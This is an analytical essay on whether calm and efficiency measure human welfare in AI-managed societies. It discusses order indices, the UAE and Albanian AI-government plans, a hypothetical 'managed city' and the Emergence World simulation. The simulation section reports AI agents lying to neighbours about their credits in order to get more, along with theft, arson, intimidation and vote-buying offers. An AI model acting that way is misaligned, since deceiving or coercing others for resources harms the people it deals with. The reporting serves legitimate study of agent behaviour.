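# Stability and Human Flourishing in AI-Managed Societies: Whether Calm and Efficiency Can Be Measured as Welfare

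## Order, efficiency, welfare and flourishing: what each word means

An AI-managed society is one in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems make or carry out most public decisions about safety, resources and services. No such society exists, but some governments have announced plans that move in that direction, and they defend those plans by promising speed, accuracy and less waste. If those promises came true and crime, disorder, waste and complaint all but vanished, would the people living there be well off?

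People give roughly four answers to whether calm and efficiency can be measured as welfare. Some think order and efficiency make up most of welfare, so the answer is more or less yes. Some think only how people feel and rate their lives counts, so we would have to ask them. Others think a good life also needs agency (the power to form one's own aims and act on them effectively) and capability (real opportunities to do or be something worthwhile). And some think freedom matters even when lacking it doesn't reduce anyone's welfare. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about facts, but a surprising amount of it comes from four words, "order", "efficiency", "welfare" and "flourishing", that speeches and official reports use almost interchangeably.

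### Order

In this report, order means the absence of crime, violence and unrest, together with people's sense that they are safe. Researchers track it with order metrics, which are counts and indices of calm and safety. Two international indices show what these metrics include.

The polling company Gallup builds its index from four survey questions, listed in *What Is the Law and Order Index?* Interviewers in 140 countries ask adults whether they feel safe walking alone at night near home, whether they have confidence in the local police, and whether, in the past year, anyone stole from their household or assaulted or mugged them. Gallup turns the favourable answers into a score from 0 to 100. The world scored 80 in 2025. Tajikistan scored highest with 96, followed by Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with 95 each, but the sampling error is 2.2 to 5.5 points, so the exact order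 at the top means little.

Two of the four questions are about events and two are about attitudes, so a country's score can rise because theft falls or because people trust the police more. Results on the attitude questions can also be well below the composite score. For example, Gallup's *What Is Global Safety?* reports that 69% of adults worldwide feel safe walking alone at night.

The Global Peace Index is a much broader instrument. The Institute for Economics & Peace (IEP), a think tank in Sydney, uses it to rank 163 states and territories on 23 indicators. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) groups them in three domains, which include the following:

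- Safety and security: the homicide rate, perceptions of criminality, violent demonstrations, political instability, terrorism, and the number of refugees and internally displaced people.
- Ongoing conflict: the number of internal and external conflicts a country fights, deaths from each, and relations with neighbouring countries.
- Militarisation: military spending as a share of national income, armed forces personnel per 100,000 people, nuclear and heavy weapons, and contributions to United Nations peacekeeping.

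IEP scores indicators from 1 (most peaceful) to 5 and weights them. Relations with neighbours make up 7.1% of the total, for instance, and nuclear and heavy weapons 4.2%. Some inputs are counts, but others depend on judgement. Country analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, decide how hostile a country's neighbours are.

The two indices disagree about some countries, sometimes by a lot. Tajikistan ranks first in the world on Gallup's index but 50th on IEP's safety and security domain. El Salvador scores 92 on Gallup's index, above the United States at 86, but ranks 117th of 163 on the same IEP domain. Gallup and IEP could both be right, because Gallup asks residents about their streets, their police and whether they have been victims of crime, while IEP also counts political instability, terrorism and displacement.

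Nepal's overall score worsened by 9.1% after the "Gen Z" protests of September 2025, the largest deterioration of any country in the 2026 edition. Violent demonstrations lower a country's ranking regardless of what the demonstrators wanted or whether they had good reason to want it. A society where people are too afraid to protest would do as well on the violent demonstrations indicator as one where they have nothing to protest about.

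None of this is a fault in an index of peace, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the index as a measure of how people's lives are going. IEP invites that reading by describing peace as a "tangible measure of human well-being and progress". Gallup makes the more modest claim that its scores correlate closely with national income, health, food security and homicide rates. That is decent evidence that order and other good things tend to occur together across existing countries, but it doesn't show whether they would still do so in a society built to maximise order.

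### Efficiency

Economists and administrators both praise efficiency, and they mean different things by it.

In economics, a state of affairs is efficient when nobody can be made better off by their own preferences without making someone else worse off. Put a little more formally, an allocation *x* is efficient if there is no feasible allocation *y* that everyone ranks at least as high as *x* and at least one person ranks higher. (Economists call this Pareto efficiency.)

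A division of goods is efficient, in one sense, if nobody could have more without someone else having less. If ten loaves are divided between two people who each want as much bread as they can get, five each is efficient. Ten for one and none for the other is also efficient, because feeding the hungry person would mean taking bread from the other. Four each, with two left to rot, is inefficient, because either person could have had more without the other having less. Most people would still choose this wasteful division over the one in which somebody starves. Efficiency in this sense rules out waste but doesn't settle how goods should be distributed.

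The efficiency test also takes people's preferences as given. Suppose a woman has stopped wanting an education because no school would ever admit her. This is an adaptive preference, one that has narrowed to fit the options a person has. An allocation that gives her no education can still count as efficient.

In administration, efficiency means more output for the same input. A well-run prison can be highly efficient in this sense. A permit office that handles twice as many applications with the same staff has doubled its efficiency, but that doesn't show whether the permits do anyone any good or whether the office turned down the right people.

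Claims about AI in government are nearly always about administrative efficiency. Readers can easily mistake them for claims about economic efficiency, which at least refers to what people want, and then for claims about welfare.

### Welfare and flourishing

Welfare, or wellbeing, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Someone who ruins her health nursing others through an epidemic may live admirably and do a great deal of good, but still be badly off herself.

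Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families:

- On mental-state theories, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good from the inside.
- On preference theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or what she would want if she knew the facts.
- On objective-goods theories, some things (friendship, knowledge and achievement are the usual candidates) make a life better even for someone who neither enjoys them nor asks for them.

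The choice of theory hardly matters in everyday cases, because chronic pain and hunger are bad on all three. The theories differ on how well off people are when they are content because they know or expect little, and an AI-managed society might contain many such people.

Subjective wellbeing refers to a kind of evidence, namely what people report about their feelings and how satisfied they are with their lives. Mental-state theorists rely heavily on these reports, while objective-goods theorists treat them as one item among several.

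Flourishing is a wider notion of a good life that includes activity, relationships, character and purpose as well as feeling good. Some objective-goods theorists would say that flourishing is welfare, properly understood. Others distinguish the two, so that a man who spends forty comfortable years watching television could have plenty of welfare without flourishing. People tend to use the word when they suspect that a comfortable population is missing something and want a name for it.

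### How much AI manages in late 2026

No AI system runs a society, or anything close to one. The boldest official plans show how large the gap still is.

The UAE probably has the most far-reaching plan for AI in government. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that within two years half of government sectors, services and operations would move to "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks themselves as well as answering questions. According to Business Today's *World's first AI-run government?* (2026), the government will evaluate performance on speed of adoption, quality of implementation and the ability to redesign workflows. These criteria all concern the rollout, so a department could do well on all three without making any resident better off.

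On 25 November 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved the strategy behind the plan. The state news agency's report, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (WAM, 2026), lists the targets: AI-supported models across 50% of government operations, a cut of at least half in the time operations take, a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of government outputs, and training for 80,000 federal employees. These are goals for administrative efficiency, and nobody has reported results against them. The 90% target is also hard to interpret without knowing how the government will measure quality. The most visible product, a concierge program named Mira, opens to the public in March 2027. It will first handle services such as work permits and passports, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

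In the two English accounts of that Cabinet meeting, WAM refers to "agentic" AI and The National to "assistive" AI. The difference matters here because an AI-managed society differs from an ordinary one with better computers mainly in that software decides cases instead of helping officials decide them. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, makes the same distinction in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. He thinks the 50% figure is achievable if it includes services in which AI assists, especially simple, high-volume ones, but he expects problems of trust, governance and accountability to keep limiting fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

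Albania's case is more famous but less substantial. In September 2025 its parliament approved a cabinet that included Diella, a chatbot named minister of state for artificial intelligence and assigned to keep corruption out of public procurement. A year later, Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, El País (Uruguay) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, citing the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications were barely finished. The government has never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

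Later announcements also describe the substantive work as still to come. The Media and Information Agency's undated government notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, sets a target of introducing AI into procurement in the autumn of the following year. Prime Minister Edi Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he added that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand.

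Albanian prosecutors are investigating alleged bid-rigging at the state agency that built Diella. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, according to bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. Still, people commission, build and maintain these systems, and a program that awards contracts fairly would do little about corruption in the agency that built it.

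### The managed city

With no real case to examine, the argument needs an imaginary one, fixed tightly enough that people who disagree about it are disagreeing about the same place. Call it the managed city, and stipulate the following:

1. AI systems make and carry out every public decision of any weight, including those on policing, housing, work, transport, health care and schooling.
2. There is no crime and no unrest, and this is true on the ground as well as in the statistics.
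3. Nobody is in want. Everyone has food, a home and medical care.
4. There are no queues and no waste, and the city is efficient in both senses of the word.
5. When anyone asks the residents how they are, they say they are content.
6. The residents choose their meals, clothes and entertainment, and decide nothing important, alone or together. They cannot overrule or replace the systems.
7. The systems have never used their power cruelly.

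If every resident gave Gallup's interviewers the favourable answer to all four questions, the city would score 100, ahead of every country on Earth.

The stipulations deliberately leave open whether residents who say they are content mean it, whether they would want the same things if they had grown up elsewhere, and what would happen if the systems began to get something badly wrong.

Those gaps leave room for four different objections to the city. The most obvious is the suspicion that suffering is hidden. Perhaps a tenth of the residents are miserable and have learned to say otherwise. This would be preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social or political pressure. Or perhaps the systems have reduced complaints by making it hard to complain. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it is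 made a target. Misery is bad on any theory of welfare, so this objection needs only evidence that the suffering exists.

Even if the reports are honest and everyone feels fine, a critic can say that goods are missing from the residents' lives. No resident has chosen a difficult project and completed it, or argued with her neighbours over how to run a school and had to live with the outcome. Whether that makes her worse off depends on which theory of welfare is right, and a more accurate mood survey would not settle that question.

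Someone can grant that every resident has as much welfare as a human being can have and still object that the residents are dominated. This objection rests on the idea of freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is used kindly. In the standard example, a slave with a gentle master may never be beaten, but he is still a slave. The objection is to the residents' standing, and it may have nothing to do with their welfare.

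The remaining possibility is that the city can no longer correct its mistakes. It might be excellent today on every theory of welfare and still be risky, because its systems could be pursuing a slightly wrong goal, or one that will be wrong when circumstances change. To correct this, someone would have to notice the problem, persuade others and have the power to act, and the residents have had no practice at any of these. Even a person who cares only about pleasant feelings has reason to worry, because the feelings of future residents are also at risk.

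These complaints are separate enough that fixing one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. An annual binding vote by residents on whether to keep the systems would remove much of the domination and some of the risk of permanent error, but the miserable tenth could be outvoted every time. Sensors in every home that read moods accurately would reveal the misery while giving still more power to systems that nobody can check.

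## A worked case: five simulated societies of AI agents and how they were scored

In 2026 a team at Emergence AI, a New York company, ran five simulated towns with ten AI agents living in each. (An agent here is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, picks its next action from a list of software tools.) *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) scored each town on eleven indicators, including crime, survival, agreement and honesty. No humans lived in these towns, so the scores are not evidence of how people would fare under AI management. But a town that did well on one indicator often did badly on another, which shows how hard it would be to score the managed city, which nobody has built.

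### The five worlds

Four of the worlds each had ten copies of one model: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, or GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Everything else was the same, including the map of more than 40 places, the rules, the ten roles, each agent's three starting credits, and the 15-day run. The team chose these models partly to save money, and the companies' best models might have behaved differently.

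An agent dies only if its energy runs out or the others vote to remove it, so a punch or a fire can't kill anyone directly. Energy drains constantly, and recharging costs credits. Agents earn credits by pitching their recent achievements to their neighbours, who vote on who deserves a grant.

Any agent at the town hall can propose a law or a change to the constitution. A proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes.

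The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. But the agents have separate tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings, and their instructions about using them are inconsistent. Each agent must maintain an "influence" score, and its prompt (the written instructions the model receives at every turn) lists punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, along with a warning that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator agent has instructions to "manufacture productive conflict". Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas, which is reasonable, but the crime figures therefore partly reflect how each model handles contradictory instructions.

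The models were the population of the simulated towns, and no model governed one. The closest thing to a government machine was a hidden administrator program, which only carried out proposals the agents had already passed. Much of the press described a different experiment. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* describes each model as controlling a town of ten agents. In Fortune, Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) describes each simulation as "governed by a different AI", and Riethmüller's *Research simulation* describes the models as ruling in a kind of SimCity.

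*AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (Desmarais, 2026), published by Euronews, reports this correctly, as does *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) in IIT Madras's magazine, Shaastra. *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026) makes a less important mistake by calling the environments closed, although the agents could read live news and search the internet.

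The mistake about who governed matters for this topic. In the simulation, ten copies of Claude lived together for two weeks without violence, and there were no independent residents for them to govern. If Claude had run a town of independent residents and crime had dropped to zero, that would have been weak evidence about AI-managed societies.

### The eleven indicators

Akkil and colleagues call their scorecard the Agent World Indicators and describe it as deliberately partial. Four of the indicators matter most here:

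- **Population health** is the number of agents alive at the end, together with any new agents the town has voted to create. No town created any.
- **Public order** is the running total of punches, thefts and acts of arson that succeeded. Failed attempts don't count.
- **Conformity** is the share of all individual votes that went in favour of a proposal. Akkil and colleagues call 55% to 85% healthy, less than that gridlock, and more than that rubber-stamping.
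- **Soft violations** are wrongs that agents commit through ordinary speech, such as lying, buying votes or blackmail. The main figure counts lies that the team could confirm.

Akkil and colleagues chose the healthy band of 55% to 85% themselves. Their reasoning is reasonable, since a town needs some agreement to pass anything, and some dissent suggests that the agents are thinking. But the team offers no evidence for those particular limits.

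The other seven indicators cover what the agents did with their time and with each other. One measures how much of the map at least three agents used, and another applies the same threshold to the 117 standard tools. Four count public posts, declared relationships, additions to the constitution and newly built tools. The economic indicator combines how evenly agents hold credits with how often they give them away. The team reports all eleven indicators separately and doesn't average them into one index.

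### The scores

The table leaves out the relationship scores, which are discussed below. Its figures come from one run per world, which the team picked as representative. The team ran each set-up several times and found the same broad pattern with different numbers, so small gaps between worlds mean little. The crime totals come from Emergence AI's blog post *Emergence World*, which has the same main title as the paper but a different subtitle. The approval shares for the Gemini, mixed and Grok worlds are derived from figures in Gizmodo.

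| | Claude | Gemini | Mixed | Grok | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end (of 10) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 352 | 183 | 2 |
| Proposals | 58 | 26 | 59 | 10 | 2 |
| Votes in favour | 98% | 73% | 63% | 80% | no votes |
| Confirmed lies | 18 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Places at least 3 agents visited | 88% | 94% | 100% | 65% | 24% |
| Tools at least 3 agents used | 73% | 77% | 82% | 56% | 21% |
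| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 360 | 18 | 12 |
| Inequality of credits (Gini, 0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Credits given away per agent per day | 0.81 | 1.40 | 4.44 | – | – |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| New tools | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All ten agents in the GPT-5-mini world died within a week because they failed to do the things that keep an agent alive. They didn't fight, and they never voted on the two proposals before them. Judged by crime alone, this world would rank a close second to the Claude world, but it had little crime because its agents did very little and then died.

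The Gemini world had by far the most crime, and the total was still rising when the run stopped, yet everyone in it survived. This is partly a result of the design, because crime can kill an agent only indirectly, for instance if a thief takes the credits it needs for energy. In a real town, that much violence would kill people. Still, a reader who judged the towns by crime count would rank this one last, below two where everyone died.

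Running totals are also misleading when populations shrink. The Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days and the Gemini agents committed 683 in 15 days, which is roughly 46 a day in both cases. The Grok world has the lower total because the agents there died sooner.

Something similar may explain the mixed world, where crime rose steeply and then levelled off. According to Emergence AI, it levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. That seems a more obvious explanation than the ones Akkil and colleagues suggest, which are that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had started to restrain themselves.

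The reported number of crimes in the mixed world differs between sources. The blog post gives 352, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by an agent called Flora, and an appendix lists 56. These discrepancies don't change the broad picture, but they occurred in a world where software logs every action, which should make crimes easier to count than in a real city with no such log.

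The Claude world looks best on survival and crime, and several news reports treated it as the success story. By the team's other yardsticks it does rather poorly. Akkil and colleagues give rough reference values for a healthy society on three more indicators, and the Claude world misses all of them:

- Its voting is far above the healthy band.
- Its agents declared 36% of the possible relationships, where more than 40% would suggest a well-connected society. They used only 5 of the 20 available labels, such as "rival" or "best friend", where more than half would suggest variety. The team also looks for an even spread across labels, and the Claude world falls short there too.
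- Its economy was too unequal and too inactive. The paper's standard for a well-functioning economy is a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one agent has everything) below 0.40, with each agent giving away more than one credit a day.

The Gemini world, with its 683 crimes, scores better than the Claude world on voting, on all three relationship measures and on giving.

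The inequality scores also need careful interpretation, because Akkil and colleagues calculate them for survivors only. With the usual formula, the maximum score is 0.67 for three agents and 0.90 for ten. The mixed world's 0.59 therefore means that one of its three survivors held roughly nine-tenths of the credits, and the gap between the mixed world and the Claude world is bigger than it looks in the table.

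### No crime, but plenty of lying

The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deception of the five. The team had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions from the five worlds and flag possible lies, then checked the flags against records of what had happened. In the typical case, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the ledger showed that it still had credits. Shaastra's claim that Claude agents stayed honest in their own world is therefore wrong.

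The total of 18 confirmed lies excludes 11 flags from two declared experiments, in which Claude agents spread false claims to see how the others would react. The team left these out because it isn't clear whether an announced experiment counts as a violation.

The ranking is less reliable than the headline implies. A lie told to five neighbours counts as five lies, and the Claude world's 29 flags come from only about six episodes. Lies about credit balances are also unusually easy to check. In the mixed world, nine flagged claims could not be checked against any record, and if all nine were lies, it would have 21 lies and overtake the Claude world. The safer conclusion is that a town can have no recorded crime while its residents cheat each other.

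The classifier raised all 29 of its flags in the Claude world after the first nine days. The crime count was zero every day, so anyone who watched only that count would have had no reason to look closer.

The automated lie classifier flagged some agents for truthfully reporting thefts and arson. In the mixed world, 7 of its 28 flags were false alarms, and in the Grok world, 4 of 8 were. If the team had counted only offers to buy votes, the Grok world might also have looked more corrupt than it was. Grok agents made about 25 such offers, but the team could confirm only one completed deal, in which two agents swapped votes and no credits changed hands.

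### What 98% approval means

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. In its blog post, Emergence AI interprets this as a "rubber-stamp dynamic", with high participation and hardly any meaningful dissent. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues also place the result in their rubber-stamp band, but they add that so many votes suggest active engagement, and they label the Claude world "stable deliberative governance". To get that label, a world needs steady voting, new rules, few violations and an intact population, but not disagreement among its agents.

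The milder reading rests on weak evidence. The town's constitution makes voting compulsory and treats silence as a breach of civic duty, so agents that follow instructions would be expected to turn out in high numbers. But the prompt also tells agents not to vote for everything, and they voted for nearly everything.

The voting rule may partly explain why 98% of the votes cast were in favour. A proposal passes automatically once six agents besides the proposer have backed it, so the last three may never vote. The Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal out of a possible nine, which fits this explanation. If the missing votes are included in the total, the share in favour falls to about 62%, well inside the healthy band. The indicator can't distinguish an agent that agreed from one that arrived too late to object, so the lower figure doesn't show that the town was healthy.

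Press coverage made the number harder to interpret. Angelo reports that all 332 votes were in favour. Gizmodo reports that the Claude world passed 98% of its proposals, which can't be right under the town's rules. Passing 57 of 58 proposals would have taken at least 342 favourable votes, and the agents cast only 332 votes in total.

A better test would be whether objections ever changed a proposal before it passed. Agents could comment on proposals and revise their own, so it may be possible to check this in the logs the team has released. Even then, the voters were ten copies of the same model, so their agreement may reflect shared training more than anything about the town.

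### What the company made of it

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in these results. Verdict notes that it builds autonomous agents for businesses, along with systems to coordinate them. The blog post ends by arguing that AI needs "formally verified safety architectures", meaning controls whose reliability engineers can prove mathematically. Gizmodo points out that the company offers them. This interest is a reason to check where the blog post goes further than the paper, though not a reason to think anyone invented the data.

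The company claimed that peaceful Claude agents took up coercive tactics in the mixed world, which suggested to it that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. The paper gives little evidence for this. One of the two Claude agents there committed no violations. The other, Kade, committed three in 4,122 actions. After Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. This looks more like retaliation than the spread of a norm.

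The stronger evidence that neighbours influence agents is a case where behaviour improved. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. Only three Grok agents lived in the mixed world, and this was one run, so much of the drop could be due to chance. If the result holds up, a group's low crime rate depends partly on which other agents it lives with.

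The blog post also claims a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability, on the grounds that the Gemini world was both the most conceptually rich and the most violent. One world isn't enough to establish a trade-off, and the mixed world was more creative when measured by volume of public writing, with about half the crime.

### The missing welfare indicator

None of the eleven indicators measures welfare, even in any loose sense that might apply to a language model. The platform collected two kinds of data that come closer, but the scorecard uses neither. It tracked each agent's needs for knowledge, self-care, energy and influence on a scale from 0 to 100. It also required every agent to end its turn with two or three words about its mood, and the prompt gives "quietly content" as an example.

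Leaving out the moods was probably wise, because an agent must name one to finish its turn properly and the prompt suggests some answers. Human residents who must report their mood to the system that runs their city might have a similar problem.

The managed city would score unevenly on these indicators. Its residents all survive and commit no crimes, so it would match the Claude world on population health and public order. But they cast no votes and write no laws, so it would share the lowest governance scores with the GPT-5-mini world, where everyone died. Akkil and colleagues would classify the absence of voting as "institutional non-participation" rather than consensus. Someone who thinks safety and supply make up most of welfare can accept that classification and still ask why non-participation should bother anyone whose life is going well.

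## The first position: order and efficiency make up most of welfare

The view that order and efficiency make up most of welfare has a respectable tradition. Its supporters think most critics of a calm, well-run society have never had to live without one.

### Security before everything else

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, just after the English Civil War. He asks readers to imagine people living with no power strong enough to stop them attacking each other. Even a farmer who isn't wicked has a reason to strike first if he can't be sure his neighbour will leave him alone, and the neighbour, who knows this, has the same reason. Farmers also have little reason to plant when someone else may take the harvest. Hobbes concludes that such a world would have no industry, shipping, large buildings, arts or letters, and that life in it would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

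Hobbes argues that security comes first because people can't have the other goods without it, so it is rational for them to hand nearly all their power to a sovereign who can keep the peace. He doesn't think they need a share in governing, and he considers the inconveniences of obeying minor compared with the miseries of civil war. A modern Hobbesian could say the same about AI systems that run a city.

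### Welfare as getting what one wants

Hobbes gives a reason to escape chaos, but no way to compare an orderly society with a slightly more orderly one. Economists do have a way, which is to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. Robert Lucas, a macroeconomist at the University of Chicago, explains the method in a lecture on how much governments can gain by stabilising the economy. Suppose a woman prefers policy B to policy A. Lucas (2003), in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, asks by what percentage her consumption under A would have to rise before she was indifferent between the two. That percentage, λ, is her welfare gain from the change:

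U((1 + λ) × consumption under A) = U(consumption under B)

U stands for utility, a number that is higher for whatever a person prefers. Lucas finds the method attractive because it has "comprehensible units and is built up from individual preferences". It therefore doesn't require an official to decide what is good for that person.

The method also supports the case for order, because people pay a lot for safety. If one of two otherwise identical flats is in a safer district and costs $100 more a month, tenants who choose it show that the extra safety is worth at least $100 a month to them. A philosopher who says that safety isn't really part of their welfare needs to justify that claim.

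### Why better technology might call for more order

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about what happens when anyone can get hold of technology much more dangerous than the neighbours' swords that worried Hobbes. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, an image that Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* also uses. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and people cannot put a ball back.

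Nuclear weapons have been harmful but not ruinous because they need rare materials and a large industrial effort. But suppose anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80. Ordinary policing tolerates some failures, but here even a few would be ruinous.

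The hypothesis is that some level of technology makes devastation nearly certain unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition states have limited power to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has limited power to solve global coordination problems, and people act from a wide range of motives. The Next Web (2019) lists his four possible ways to make such a world safe:

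1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that there is no large population of actors with the full human range of motives.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI software watches the feeds for anything suspicious. He concludes that there is a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The risk that the same powers would make tyranny easier to impose and harder to end might outweigh it.

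Bostrom claims only that nobody could reasonably be confident that the urn contains no black ball. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports only the kind of order that prevents devastation, and gives no reason to want a city without queues, graffiti or noisy marches.

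### What is a steadier life worth?

Economists have tried to quantify the value of stability. They mostly study consumption rather than crime, but their calculations show which kinds of stability matter most.

This position starts from risk aversion, which is a preference for a sure thing over a gamble with the same average. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether someone consumes $30,000 or $50,000 this year. Most people would rather have $40,000 for certain, because losing $10,000 matters more to them than gaining $10,000. In economists' terms, utility rises with consumption, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

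The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person consumes more. At γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much. At γ = 2 it is worth four times as much, and at γ = 4, sixteen times.

Let *c* be a person's average consumption, and suppose her consumption fluctuates around *c* by a random percentage with mean zero and variance σ². The standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of a swing. What share *p* of her consumption would she give up to eliminate the fluctuations?

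1. If she keeps the fluctuations, her average utility is about u(*c*) + ½u″(*c*)*c*²σ². The ups and downs cancel, and what remains is the effect of the curve's bend, u″. This is negative because the curve flattens, so fluctuations lower her utility.
2. If she pays to remove them, her utility is about u(*c*) − u′(*c*)*cp*, where u′ is the value of a little extra consumption.
3. At the most she would pay, the two are equal. Solving for *p* gives ½ × (−*c*u″/u′) × σ².
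4. The expression in brackets is the definition of γ, so *p* ≈ ½γσ².

The coin toss lets us check the formula. A $10,000 swing on $40,000 makes σ = 0.25, so at γ = 1 the formula gives 3.1%, or $1,250, compared with an exact answer of about $1,270.

Lucas gets the same formula from a model in which consumption fluctuates around a steadily growing trend. In American data for 1947 to 2001, σ was 0.032, so consumption per person was typically about 3% above or below its trend. At γ = 1, the cost of those fluctuations is ½ × 0.032², or about 0.05% of consumption, which is $20 a year for someone who consumes $40,000. At γ = 4, the top of the range Lucas gives for common practice, it is about 0.2%, or $82.

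The numbers are so small because the formula squares the swings, and the square of 3% is about a tenth of 1%. Lucas's original 1987 calculation gave an even smaller figure, 0.008%, according to Barlevy (2005).

By comparison, Lucas puts the gain from ending 10% inflation at about 1% of income, about twenty times as much. He also cites an estimate that adopting American tax rates would benefit French households as much as a 20% rise in consumption, though the estimate assumes that taxes alone explain why the French work fewer hours. He concludes that better incentives to work and save are worth far more than further smoothing. A defender of the first position can accept this, since it makes efficiency the larger part of the case.

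### Where the small number might be wrong

Perhaps people dislike risk much more than Lucas assumes. American shares have historically returned about 6 percentage points a year more than bonds. Standard models need a γ of perhaps 40 or 50 to explain the whole gap as a reward for risk. Thomas Tallarini built a model that fits the gap and found that fluctuations cost 10% of consumption. Lucas replies that nobody has found such extreme caution anywhere else, for example in the insurance people buy or the wages they demand for jobs with risky earnings. That seems a good reply, since people that cautious would behave very differently.

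Lucas also cites Fernando Alvarez and Urban Jermann, who used market prices to estimate what investors would pay for steadier consumption. Removing all variability would be worth about 30% of consumption, but removing only cycles of eight years or less would be worth about 0.3%. Lucas thinks policy could remove less than a third of that, for a gain of about 0.1%.

The average also hides large differences between households. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith modelled an economy in which households differ in wealth and can't fully insure themselves against losing work. Removing the business cycle was worth about 0.1% of consumption on average, but 4% to unemployed people with little wealth. The very wealthy gained up to 2%, and a large group in the middle lost. The results for the poor depend heavily on unemployment benefits, and Lucas accepts that the welfare loss from business cycles would be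 much larger without them. So a society can help its most exposed members a good deal by insuring them against ruin, whether or not the economy as a whole becomes steadier.

A third doubt comes from Gadi Barlevy, who argues in *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth* that fluctuations can lower the growth rate itself, which would make them much more harmful. Lucas reports gains of up to 7% of consumption from models of this kind, but he objects that the results depend on one parameter about which there is little evidence.

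### Disasters are a different matter

Lucas's σ comes from US data after 1947, a period without a depression or a war on US soil. Robert Barro, an economist at Harvard, included events like the world wars and the Great Depression. In *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (2009), he calculates that society would willingly give up around 20% of GDP every year to eliminate rare disasters, some four hundred times Lucas's 0.05%, and about 1.5% to eliminate ordinary fluctuations. His calculation uses a γ of 3 to 4, which is not extreme risk aversion.

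A simplified example shows why disasters have such a large effect on welfare. Suppose someone normally consumes $40,000 a year, and each year there is a 2% chance of a disaster that cuts this to $24,000, with full recovery the year after. At γ = 4, she would give up about 2.3% of her normal consumption, or $920 a year, to remove this risk. The average loss accounts for only $320 of that, and she would pay the other $600 because each dollar matters more to her when she has less to spend. By comparison, she would pay $82 to remove ordinary business cycles.

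Barro's figure is larger still, partly because the economy in his model never returns to its earlier trend after a fall. That assumption also helps explain why he finds a larger welfare loss from ordinary fluctuations than Lucas, in whose model the economy always returns to trend.

I think it is roughly true that preventing catastrophe is worth a great deal and smoothing ordinary life is worth little, but recessions are hard to place in either category. *Disasters Everywhere*, a study of advanced economies since 1870, presents evidence that every business cycle is lopsided and resembles a "mini-disaster". It estimates that households would give up about 15% of consumption to avoid such cycles, even with low risk aversion. *Markups Gaps and the Welfare Costs of Business Cycles* (Galí, Gertler and López-Salido, 2007) finds that fluctuations cause only modest efficiency losses on average, but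 that major recessions cause significant losses even after subtracting the gains from the boom before.

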